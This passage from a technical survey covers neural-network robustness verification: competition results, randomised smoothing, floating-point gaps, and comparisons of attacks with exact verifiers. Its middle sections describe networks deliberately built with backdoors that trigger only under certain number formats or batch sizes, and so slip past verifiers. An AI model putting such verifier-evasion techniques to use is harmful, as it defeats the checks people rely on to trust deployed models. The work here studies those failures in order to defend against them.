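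These results describe the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose their networks to encode formulas and did not examine how likely training is to produce such networks. They note that average-case results are very difficult to obtain. Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. Vidal and Ferry report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) that the best mixed-integer solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through improvements in algorithms and hardware combined.

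VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, included a set of logic puzzles in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposer converted 100 formulas, with up to 100 variables, into networks, and that 50 of the formulas had a solution and 50 did not. Three of the seven tools solved all 100. Another, PyRAT, found a counterexample for every formula that had a solution, but proved only 9 of the other 50 networks safe.

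### What finishes in the competition

The competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do on an ordinary machine. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, which consists of one network, one region of inputs and one property to check. The limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours. Each team chooses one of three rented machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors and a single card. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a card with 24 GB of memory.

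In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. These included all 186 queries about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and some never finished. In 2025, three tools answered every query within the 116-second limit.

All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left unresolved involve image classifiers, which are harder to verify than the high overall share suggests. The table gives its results on six image benchmarks, three from the main track and three (the vision transformers, traffic signs and VGG-16) from an additional track.

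| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Fully connected, on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
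| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The last column combines time-outs, crashes and answers of "unknown", all of which score zero. The time limit was 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer instances, and up to 480 seconds for the traffic signs.

These shares do not apply to ordinary test images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a fast relaxed verifier could already certify, so an unfiltered test set would contain more easy cases.

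For the vision transformers, the team also removed every image that PGD broke with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. Given up to 100 seconds for each of the 200 remaining images, α,β-CROWN proved 125 robust and found no adversarial examples for the other 75. On these networks, surviving the attack was good evidence of robustness, although some of the 75 unresolved images could still have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

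The transformers were also much shallower and less accurate than state-of-the-art classifiers, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on unaltered images. The perturbation budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports run times for the same benchmark. One tool certified many instances in about 1.1 seconds each when no other tool had an answer. On two other instances, competing tools took between 27 and 55 seconds. This difference could come from a better method or a weaker kind of guarantee.

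In the 2025 competition, NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as robust, nearly twice as many as α,β-CROWN, which found counterexamples for 29. Since 190 and 29 add up to more than 200, α,β-CROWN must have found counterexamples for at least 19 of the instances that NNV reported as robust. NNV's results probably come from a method its developers had added, which uses conformal prediction to infer the range of outputs from samples. This method scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

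### From one query to a whole test set

Computing an exact distance takes longer than verifying at a single budget, because it requires several queries per image and the later ones tend to be the hardest. As binary search converges on d*, the lowest margin in the region gets close to zero, and only a very tight bound can resolve the query. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found that an exact verifier often became extremely slow as their search approached the point where its answer changed.

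After working with MNIST, Bosman and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and tried to measure the distribution of distances with α,β-CROWN. Exact verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions on either dataset. Unanswered queries widen the range for d*, so the resulting curve partly reflects the verifier's limits.

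Sharing work between images shortens verification somewhat. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, group images that activate similar ReLUs. Their program analyses each image separately up to an intermediate layer, then tries to prove the whole group robust at once. If the proof fails, it removes one suspect image and continues with the others. On sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, this cut the average total time from 13 hours to 5, and in the best case from 24 hours to 6. The gain is worthwhile on a small network, but much too small to offset the exponential growth in verification time on a large one.

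### What makes a network easier to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how often verifiers leave an instance unresolved. In the competition, the largest network in the table had no unresolved instances, partly because some of its queries allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were the smallest networks and had the largest share of unresolved instances. Transformers contain softmax functions and products of computed values, which are harder to bound than a ReLU.

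Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen state that exact verification of a ReLU network takes time exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs. That number depends on both the network and the budget, because a smaller budget leaves more ReLUs fixed in one state. Depth also matters, because small uncertainties in the early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

Two networks that compute the same function may differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The program ReLUSplitter rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are undecided while its outputs stay the same. In a competition benchmark that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of 220 instances and PyRAT settled 77.

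Training can make a network easier to verify. Certified training produces networks on which simple bounds are fairly tight. Another approach is adversarial training with a penalty for ReLUs that change state within the budget. Jia and Rinard trained networks this way, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. An exact verifier could prove 94.63% of MNIST test images robust at a budget of 0.1, and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

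Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training alone generally increased the computation needed for verification. One likely reason is that verifying a robust input requires a complete proof, while a query on a fragile network can end as soon as the verifier finds a single adversarial example.

Someone with a particular network can find out quickly whether verification is an option:

1. Export the network to ONNX, the file format that the competition uses, and check that a verifier supports all its layers. α,β-CROWN handles convolutions, residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers, though it needs a commercial solver licence for certain problems.
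2. Run a relaxed verifier at the intended budget on a few dozen test images. This takes little time and shows how many ReLUs are undecided and how many images already have a certificate.
3. Attack the remaining images, then give an exact verifier a few minutes on each survivor.

If most survivors remain unresolved after the third step, longer time limits may not help much, because one more undecided ReLU can double the work. Verifiers have become easier to use. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example for the 2026 edition of MATLAB, runs α,β-CROWN on ONNX files through a support package. But Bosman and colleagues note that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

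### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size, because it only needs to run the network and never analyses its layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and records the network's answer, many times over. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the network would return most often. If the network returns that class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 length below

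R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2 at 0.977.

The formula holds because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. After a small move, the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, which limits how much the share of wrong answers can grow. The share grows fastest if all the inputs the network gets wrong lie on the far side of a flat boundary. In this worst case, it reaches one half exactly at distance R.

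Nobody can calculate p for a real network, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. Suppose this limit may be wrong 0.1% of the time. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the limit is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the radius is at most 3.2σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Increasing σ extends the radius without requiring more samples, but more noise makes the images harder to classify, and the network usually has to be trained on noisy images.

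A run with 100,000 copies takes roughly ten times as much computation as the standard AutoAttack on an image on which all four of its attacks fail. The time grows only in proportion to the network's running time, so the method can still be used where exact verification is infeasible. It suits L2 budgets best. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, and up to 12.2 on an image with 150,528 values, the input size of VGG-16. With σ = 1, the method could not cover changes of length 12.2.

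The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The one-input network from the previous section, for example, classifies inputs between −0.88 and 2 correctly. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, noisy copies fall in that range with probability 0.961, which gives a certified radius of just under 0.88. If the network also misclassified inputs between −0.30 and −0.29, its own adversarial distance would drop to 0.29. But fewer than 1% of noisy copies would land in that interval, so the smoothed classifier's certified radius would fall only to 0.84. A company that obtained this certificate but deployed the original network would have no guarantee. To use the certificate, it would have to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network many times for each prediction.

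### The network on paper and the network in the computer

A similar gap exists for exact verifiers, because their proofs assume that the network calculates with real numbers, while computers round the result of each operation. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the answer. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, numbers just above 2²⁴ are two apart, and 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

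Jia and Rinard used such rounding errors to refute certificates for networks that they had trained in good faith. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, starting from images that it had certified:

1. They darkened the image until the verifier's answer was about to change from robust to not robust, and kept a version that still had a certificate. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have lost it.
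2. They used the verifier to find the point in the permitted region where the margin was lowest, which was now barely above zero.
3. They changed small patches of that image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel each time, and kept any change that lowered the margin in the program that actually ran the network.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five implementations of convolution, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial example within the budget even though the verifier had declared that none existed. The most vulnerable implementation, which failed in 32 of its 64 cases, uses Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

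The relaxed verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but, correctly, none of the darkened ones. Its bounds lie below the true minimum, and this slack was larger than the rounding error. Exact verifiers have no such slack, so they are more vulnerable to rounding errors at the edge of the certified region.

#### Bounding the ideal network does not bound the deployed one

Some verifiers allow for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the result of exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough if the deployed network may add numbers in a different order from the verifier.

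A verifier can return an interval that is correct for the exact sum but excludes a value that a real computer can produce, because rounding depends on the order of addition. For example, a verifier that adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ in single precision never needs to round, and returns an interval that contains only 512. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones loses each 1 to rounding, and gets 0 after adding −2²⁴.

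The proof by Szász and colleagues covers interval bounds and zonotopes, and they show that the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval bounds in this case. If the deployed program always uses one known order of operations, interval bounds are safe as long as the verifier uses the same order and number format. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, the verifier must allow for the worst one, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

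They then exploited the gap by adding a unit to a robustly trained MNIST network. The unit calculates a sum like the one above and switches the network's answers to wrong ones if the result shows that the network is running in a particular environment. With a version that reacts to single precision, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. With another that reacts to the order of addition, its accuracy on a graphics card with PyTorch was 98.11% when images arrived in batches of ten and 0.11% when they arrived one at a time.

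Ten verifier set-ups were tested on these networks with 100 test images. A set-up passed if it detected the backdoor on every image and certified none of them. None passed on the networks that react to a difference in number format. All ten passed on the network that reacts to batch size, because ordinary interval bounds happen to cover both possible results of the sum the backdoor relies on. Six failed on a harder version, and all ten failed on the hardest. The hardest backdoor did not trigger in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so its practical danger is less clear.

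An earlier attack exploited the verifier's arithmetic instead. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a network whose backdoor causes numerical errors in the optimisation solver inside some verifiers, which makes those verifiers miss it. When Szász and colleagues repeated this test, three set-ups that rely on optimisation missed the backdoor and five others caught it. Verifiers that only propagate sound bounds don't use a solver, so they avoid these errors. A mismatch between the verified and the deployed network affects both kinds of verifier.

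#### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The same issue arose in VNN-COMP 2025, where nobody was trying to exploit it. While preparing the report, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results (*Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, 2025). One set accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property exactly on the evaluation machine, and the other allows a tolerance of one millionth.

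The tolerance hardly affected the ranking, swapping only fifth and sixth place, but it had a much larger effect on the number of errors. In the main track, wrong answers, including violations reported without a valid counterexample, rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for most of the increase, but the count for the other six tools also rose, from 7 to 58. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule.

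### Testing verifiers on known answers

When nobody knows the right answer, a false certificate of robustness goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, addresses this by using networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks such as PGD have difficulty finding. All 50 of its instances have a counterexample, so any certificate is wrong.

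α,β-CROWN, whose own team proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample in all 50 instances. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, found 30 and issued 12 false certificates. CORA found none and issued 18. Under the strict rule for counterexamples, these 30 false certificates even earned points, because the scoring relied on the counterexamples that other tools supplied. Kaulen and colleagues say that future editions may use the known answers instead. They also name a longer-term goal, which is to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

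SobolBox treats a failed search as a certificate, so checking its answers directly tests that practice. It samples inputs evenly across the permitted region, refines the most promising ones and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. One benchmark tested it on text classifiers with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, which are small enough for α,β-CROWN to settle all 1,080 instances within 20 seconds each. SobolBox declared 816 instances safe. With the tolerance, 403 of those answers (49%) were wrong.

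That figure is evidence against sampling, but weaker evidence against gradient attacks. SobolBox treats the network as a black box. Also, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 60% of the instances, so even a fairly good search would have left many vulnerable instances among those where it found no counterexample. The example does show that a weak search can miss counterexamples even in small, low-dimensional problems.

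### If the model builder is honest

The most serious of these failures occur only when someone designs the network to cause them. The backdoors of Szász and colleagues depend on units that ordinary training would not produce, and Jia and Rinard had to choose the network's structure and weights themselves to make CROWN issue a false certificate. An untrusted supplier could design such a network, which is a serious objection to relying on a certificate for a model bought from one. The certificate needs to cover the exact number format, library, hardware and batch size that the buyer will use, and the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested do not cover these.

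If the network was built honestly, rounding errors matter only for inputs very close to the edge of the certified region. Jia and Rinard had to darken each image with great precision to produce such inputs. The largest margin their random changes overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, and most of the 320 attempts failed. Ordinary test images will rarely be so close to the edge, so these errors should barely affect a certified accuracy measured over thousands of images. An attacker who can choose the input could still exploit them, because the darkened images were valid inputs to an honestly built network.

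A simple precaution is to count an input as certified only if the verifier's bound on the margin is clearly above zero, or if the proof also holds at a slightly larger budget. Jia and Rinard warn that neither guarantees soundness, since the size of the rounding error depends on the network and its scores may have any scale. Rounding all weights and activations to a coarse grid is more reliable, because every implementation then gives the same result. Such networks exist, but researchers know less about how to train and verify them.

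Software errors and undeclared shortcuts are a greater concern for honest users than rounding, because they can affect inputs well inside the certified region. Even with the tolerance, and leaving out SobolBox and the planted counterexamples, the competition's main track recorded 28 wrong answers. Nineteen were NNV's on CIFAR-100, a tenth of the instances it had reported as robust there. Some of the 28 may be due to rounding rather than bugs. Even so, tools differ enough that a certificate's reliability depends on which verifier and version produced it, the settings used, and the verifier's record on instances with known answers.

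## How close attacks come to the exact distance

When an exact verifier finishes, its answer shows how far off an attack was on the same input. Few researchers have made this comparison, and all of them used networks small enough to verify. Some counted the vulnerable inputs that an attack failed to break at a fixed perturbation budget. Others measured how far the attack's distance exceeded the exact distance, d*.

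### One attack on ten images

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten MNIST test images, once for each of the nine wrong digits. The network was fully connected, with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They then used binary search with Reluplex, an early exact verifier, to find the distance to the nearest adversarial example for each wrong digit to within 0.001. They repeated both steps with an adversarially trained version of the network, and with the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels.

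The table covers only the searches that finished.

| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

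Setting aside the row with only six finished searches, Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks come close to the optimum. But errors on single images can be much larger than the averages. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's, so the attack overestimated d* by 43% or 67%.

Gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example, as it did on the one-input network described earlier. When the researchers first moved the image slightly towards that example, which they knew from the verifier, gradient descent found it. Moving the image in random directions did not help much, so random restarts may not fix this kind of failure.

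An image with a large gap for one wrong digit also tended to have large gaps for the others. Attacking every wrong class in turn, as two of AutoAttack's components do, therefore protects less against a large error than the same number of independent attempts would.

More than half of the searches on the ordinary network under L∞ did not finish. The published averages imply that the attack's mean distance was about 0.078 in those cases, nearly twice the 0.042 in the finished ones. The 11.6% error for this network therefore comes mainly from images near the decision boundary, and the error in the unfinished cases is unknown.

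### PGD at a fixed budget

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on eleven combinations of network and L∞ budget. The table converts their error rates into accuracies. A range in the fourth column means the verifier reached its time limit on some images. The last column gives the share of correctly classified but vulnerable images that PGD failed to break.

| Network and training | Budget | Attacked accuracy | True robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy | Missed by PGD |
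|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 97.38% | 97.26–97.27% | 95.55% | 7–8% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% | none | 3–50% |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% | 12% |
| MNIST, fully connected, certified | 0.1 | 88.49% | 69.19–85.64% | 65.23% | 28–72% |
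| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% | 18% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% | 58.02% | 34% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 46.41% | 15–18% |
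| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 21.48% | 18–23% |

The small convolutional MNIST network was trained and tested separately at each of four perturbation budgets. PGD overstates robust accuracy by more as the budget rises, from 0.27 percentage points at a budget of 0.1 to 9.76 points at 0.4.

PGD mostly misses adversarial examples when d* is close to the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer random starts then lead to an adversarial example. At the same d*, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger budgets. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the weakness near the budget by training a network to have most of its adversarial examples just inside the budget, so that it looks robust to PGD when it isn't.

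A single PGD run is a weak attack by current standards, and these miss rates provide little evidence about what several different attacks would achieve together.

### Seven attacks against the exact distance

The largest comparison is by Marro and Lombardi, who measured distances instead of counting successful attacks at one perturbation budget. They used 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10, with three small architectures for each dataset. They trained each architecture normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with pruning and a penalty for ReLUs that change state. This gave 18 configurations with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

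For every image and network, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran seven methods under the L∞ norm: PGD, the closely related basic iterative method (BIM), FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, Brendel-Bethge and plain uniform noise. Methods that need a budget searched for the smallest one at which they succeeded.
2. They kept the nearest adversarial example that any of the seven had found.
3. They gave its distance to MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, as an upper limit, and let the verifier look for the true minimum. It had two minutes for a first run and up to two hours for a second.
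4. They discarded the cases in which MIPVerify had not closed in on an exact value.

The mean distance found by the seven attacks was 4.09% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.21% above on CIFAR-10, averaged over the nine configurations of each dataset. The next table gives the overestimate for each configuration and, in brackets, the share of images for which the verifier produced an exact distance.

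| Network | Parameters | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial, with ReLU penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A, fully connected | 79,510 | 1.5% (95%) | 2.5% (>99%) | 2.1% (82%) |
| MNIST B, one convolution | 2,674 | 3.4% (75%) | 4.3% (86%) | 4.8% (76%) |
| MNIST C, one convolution | 3,098 | 4.5% (86%) | 8.8% (97%) | 4.8% (96%) |
| CIFAR-10 A, one convolution | 18,234 | 1.6% (81%) | 4.4% (83%) | 0.3% (93%) |
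| CIFAR-10 B, one convolution | 11,330 | 1.4% (56%) | 3.2% (59%) | 1.4% (82%) |
| CIFAR-10 C, two convolutions | 1,922 | 2.1% (100%) | 3.1% (100%) | 2.4% (100%) |

Adversarial training increased the error on all six architectures and nearly doubled it on average. People mostly run robustness tests on networks that have had some adversarial training, so the middle column is a better guide than the overall means.

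Marro and Lombardi also report that the attacks came within 1/255 of the exact distance, which is one grey level in an ordinary image file, on 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The exact distances on the CIFAR-10 networks are often only a few grey levels, so an attack can come within one level and still have a large relative error. For example, PGD alone overestimated these distances by 19% but came within one level on 77% of images.

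The other measure is R², the share of the variation in exact distances that a linear function of the attack's distances accounts for. It averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. A high R² means that the attack's error is predictable, but the error can still be large. Uniform noise on CIFAR-10, for example, gave distances about thirteen times too large, with an R² of 0.91.

They argue that certification requires an attack's error to be predictable. An attack that always overestimated d* by 10% would be as good as an exact verifier for many purposes, since dividing its result by 1.1 would give d*.

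### What it cost

The whole study, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or a little over one core-hour for each of the roughly 40,600 pairs of image and network. Running the seven methods with faster settings on one desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card took about eight hours, or 0.7 seconds per pair.

The faster attacks were almost as accurate, with mean overestimates of 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, so giving the same attacks more computing time improved accuracy only slightly. The eight hours do not include the about three months that Marro and Lombardi spent choosing the attack parameters by hand, using 250 images per dataset that they excluded from the results. Someone who runs the same attacks on a new network with default settings may get less accurate estimates.

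How close an attack comes to the exact distance can depend heavily on its settings. The Brendel-Bethge attack overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by 51% with the faster parameters and by 509% with the slower ones, which were supposed to be stronger. The slow version took 25 times as many steps, but each was a hundred times smaller, so it probably ran out of steps far from the nearest adversarial example.

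### Which attacks a pool needs

No single method came close to the accuracy of the seven together. These are the mean overestimates with the slower settings:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
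| All seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool was the most accurate attack on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it was about half as accurate as PGD. A user who chose an attack because it did well on one dataset could easily choose the wrong one for another.

Three well-chosen attacks provided most of the accuracy of all seven. PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge together overestimated MNIST distances by 4.7%, and PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool together overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by 2.5%. Adding FGSM and uniform noise to either pool did not measurably improve the estimates.

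An attack that is inaccurate on average can still improve the pool, because the pool keeps only the nearest result for each image. Removing Brendel-Bethge from the MNIST pool raised the overestimate from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack, although three others were more accurate on their own. The CIFAR-10 pool was also slightly worse without it, despite its very poor average there. Marro and Lombardi conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number, at least for predictability.

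The published UG100 dataset contains all the adversarial examples from this comparison, both exact and heuristic. Developers of a new attack can run it on the same images and networks and compare the distances it finds with the true minimum distances, without repeating the verification.

### Correcting the overestimate

If the overestimate is predictable, a correction can remove most of it. The simplest is to fit a straight line to pairs of attack distance a and exact distance d*, and to use the line's value as the estimate:

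estimated d* = α₀ + α₁ · a

This removes the average error but not the scatter around the line. With an R² of 0.992, the standard deviation of the scatter is √0.008, or about 9%, of the standard deviation of the distances.

Half of the corrected values are likely to be too high, which makes the correction unsuitable for someone who wants assurance. Marro and Lombardi therefore also fit the line by quantile regression, which places it so that a chosen share of the exact distances lies below it. With the share set at 1%, the corrected distance should exceed d* on only one image in a hundred. This produces more false alarms, because the correction pushes the estimated distances of many robust inputs below the budget.

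They tested this by fitting the line on four fifths of the images and checking it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. They did so for all 18 configurations with both sets of attack parameters. In 35 of these 36 cases, the corrected distance was too high on an average of 0.9% to 1.3% of images. In the remaining case, the CIFAR-10 A network with the ReLU penalty, the average was 4.1%. Each held-out fifth contained roughly 400 images, so 1% is about four images.

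The correction requires exact distances from the network in question. It is a practical way to save work on a network that a verifier can handle, because someone could verify a few hundred images, fit the line and use attacks for the rest. There is no evidence that a line fitted on one network suits another, and it may not, since the overestimates in the table of configurations range from 0.3% to 8.8%. Dividing every distance by 1.04 would leave the distances for the adversarially trained MNIST C network more than 4% too high.

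Like the miss rates discussed earlier, the 1% holds only for images drawn at random, not for ones that an adversary chooses.

### How far the 4% can be trusted

These results are good evidence that a combination of attacks comes within a few per cent of d* on small, ordinary networks, but several features of the study make it risky to assume the same elsewhere.

#### Missing images

MIPVerify did not produce an exact distance for 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and the attacks may have done worst on those cases. It used the attack's distance to limit its search, so a poor attack result left it a larger region to cover, with more undecided ReLUs, and made it more likely to run out of time.

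The error on the discarded images is unknown, but a rough calculation suggests that its effect is limited. If the attacks had overestimated those distances by 20% on average, and the distances were otherwise typical, the overall figures would rise to about 6% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The results for the CIFAR-10 C network are also somewhat reassuring, because the verifier solved every image there and the overestimates of 2.1% to 3.1% are close to those for the other networks, although it is the smallest network in the study.

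#### Small networks and small budgets

No network in the study has more than two hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained networks classified only 48% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. Larger networks have more linear pieces and therefore more local minima where an attack can get stuck. Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not hold for other data distributions or other defended models.

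The training budget may matter as much as network size. Adversarial training here used a budget of 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Tjeng and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed was four times as high on a network trained with a budget of 0.4 as on one trained with 0.1, which is itself twice the MNIST budget here. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a much larger error in the tests by Brendel and colleagues, also on an adversarially trained MNIST network, which also suggests that the training budget matters.

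#### No masked gradients

All 18 networks were trained in ways that leave their gradients usable, so the study did not test how well attacks work against a defence that masks gradients. Every gradient attack in the pool could fail against such a defence for the same reason.

#### A newer comparison

*Empirical Analysis of Upper Bounds for Robustness Distributions using Adversarial Attacks*, by Aaron Berger, Nils Eberhardt, Annelot Bosman and three colleagues, compares attacks with verifiers. The researchers come from several of the groups behind the earlier work on robustness distributions. Their code repository, ADA-research's *Robustness-Estimation-Experiments*, contains trained networks and scripts for MNIST but no results, so it does not yet change the estimate of the error. The code uses ADA's Python package *VERONA*, which runs attacks and computes distributions of distances, with AutoAttack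 and exact verifiers as optional additions. Anyone with a small network can use *VERONA* to measure the overestimate directly instead of relying on a figure from another study.

### How far certificates fall short

Relaxed verifiers underestimate the exact distance, usually by much more than attacks overestimate it. Tjeng and colleagues compared several relaxed certificates with exact distances on 100 MNIST images, using small networks that had no robust training. Under the L∞ norm, the best certified radius averaged less than half the exact distance. The gap was larger on deeper networks.

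Salman and colleagues tested whether a better relaxation would close the gap between the distance found by attacks and the certified radius. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best possible relaxation of each layer taken separately, which for ReLU networks is the triangle described earlier. This relaxation improved only slightly on a much faster method. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with various kinds of training, the distance found by PGD was still 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius.

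Part of that gap is PGD's error. On Marro and Lombardi's networks, PGD alone overestimated distances by 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10. If its distances were 20% too high here as well, the exact distances would still be about 1.25 to 4.2 times the certified radii, and most of the gap would come from the relaxation.

The accuracies in the PGD table follow a similar pattern. In the five rows where the true robust accuracy is known exactly, PGD overstated it by 0.3 to 9.8 points, while the earlier certificates understated it by 1.4 to 13.5 points. PGD was closer in all five rows, even though four of the five networks had been trained to make such certificates succeed.

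#### Whether later verifiers have narrowed the gap

The limit that Salman and colleagues found applies to methods that relax each layer separately. It does not apply to semidefinite programming, which can represent relations between units, or to branch and bound.

Maleki and Adibi combine several relaxed verifiers, starting with a fast linear one and passing the inputs it cannot certify to slower semidefinite ones. At a budget of 0.1, this left at most 12% of inputs uncertified on the two networks they tested. PGD broke 12% of inputs on one network and 10% on the other, so at most about 2% of inputs were neither broken nor certified. They note that more inputs become borderline at intermediate budgets such as 0.15, where the fast verifier fails more often.

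Exact verifiers have also improved. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents one for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. With a limit of 30 minutes per instance on most networks, this verifier verified 99.8% of the candidate instances when three pixels could change, 98.8% with four, and 86.6% with five.

The gap is now narrow at modest budgets on small networks and on those trained with verification in mind. It has not narrowed as much on deep networks, where relaxed verifiers still lose too much precision, according to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025). Even the winner of the 2025 competition left 71 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances unresolved.

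### From distance to accuracy

Published evaluations mostly report accuracies. How much an error in distance changes an accuracy depends on how many inputs have a d* close to the budget.

Suppose that the logarithm of d* follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that every attack distance is too high by the same fraction k. An input survives the attack if (1 + k)·d* exceeds ε, which is the same as

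ln d* > ln ε − ln(1 + k)

The overestimate thus has the same effect as lowering the budget by a factor of 1 + k. If A is the true robust accuracy and Φ the normal distribution function, then

attacked accuracy = Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) + ln(1 + k)/s )

If the median distance equals the budget, the true robust accuracy is 50%. With s = 0.5, an attack that overestimates distances by 4% would put it at Φ(ln(1.04)/0.5) = Φ(0.078) = 53.1%, about three percentage points too high.

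The same formula works for certificates, with a negative k. The table applies it to the errors reported above.

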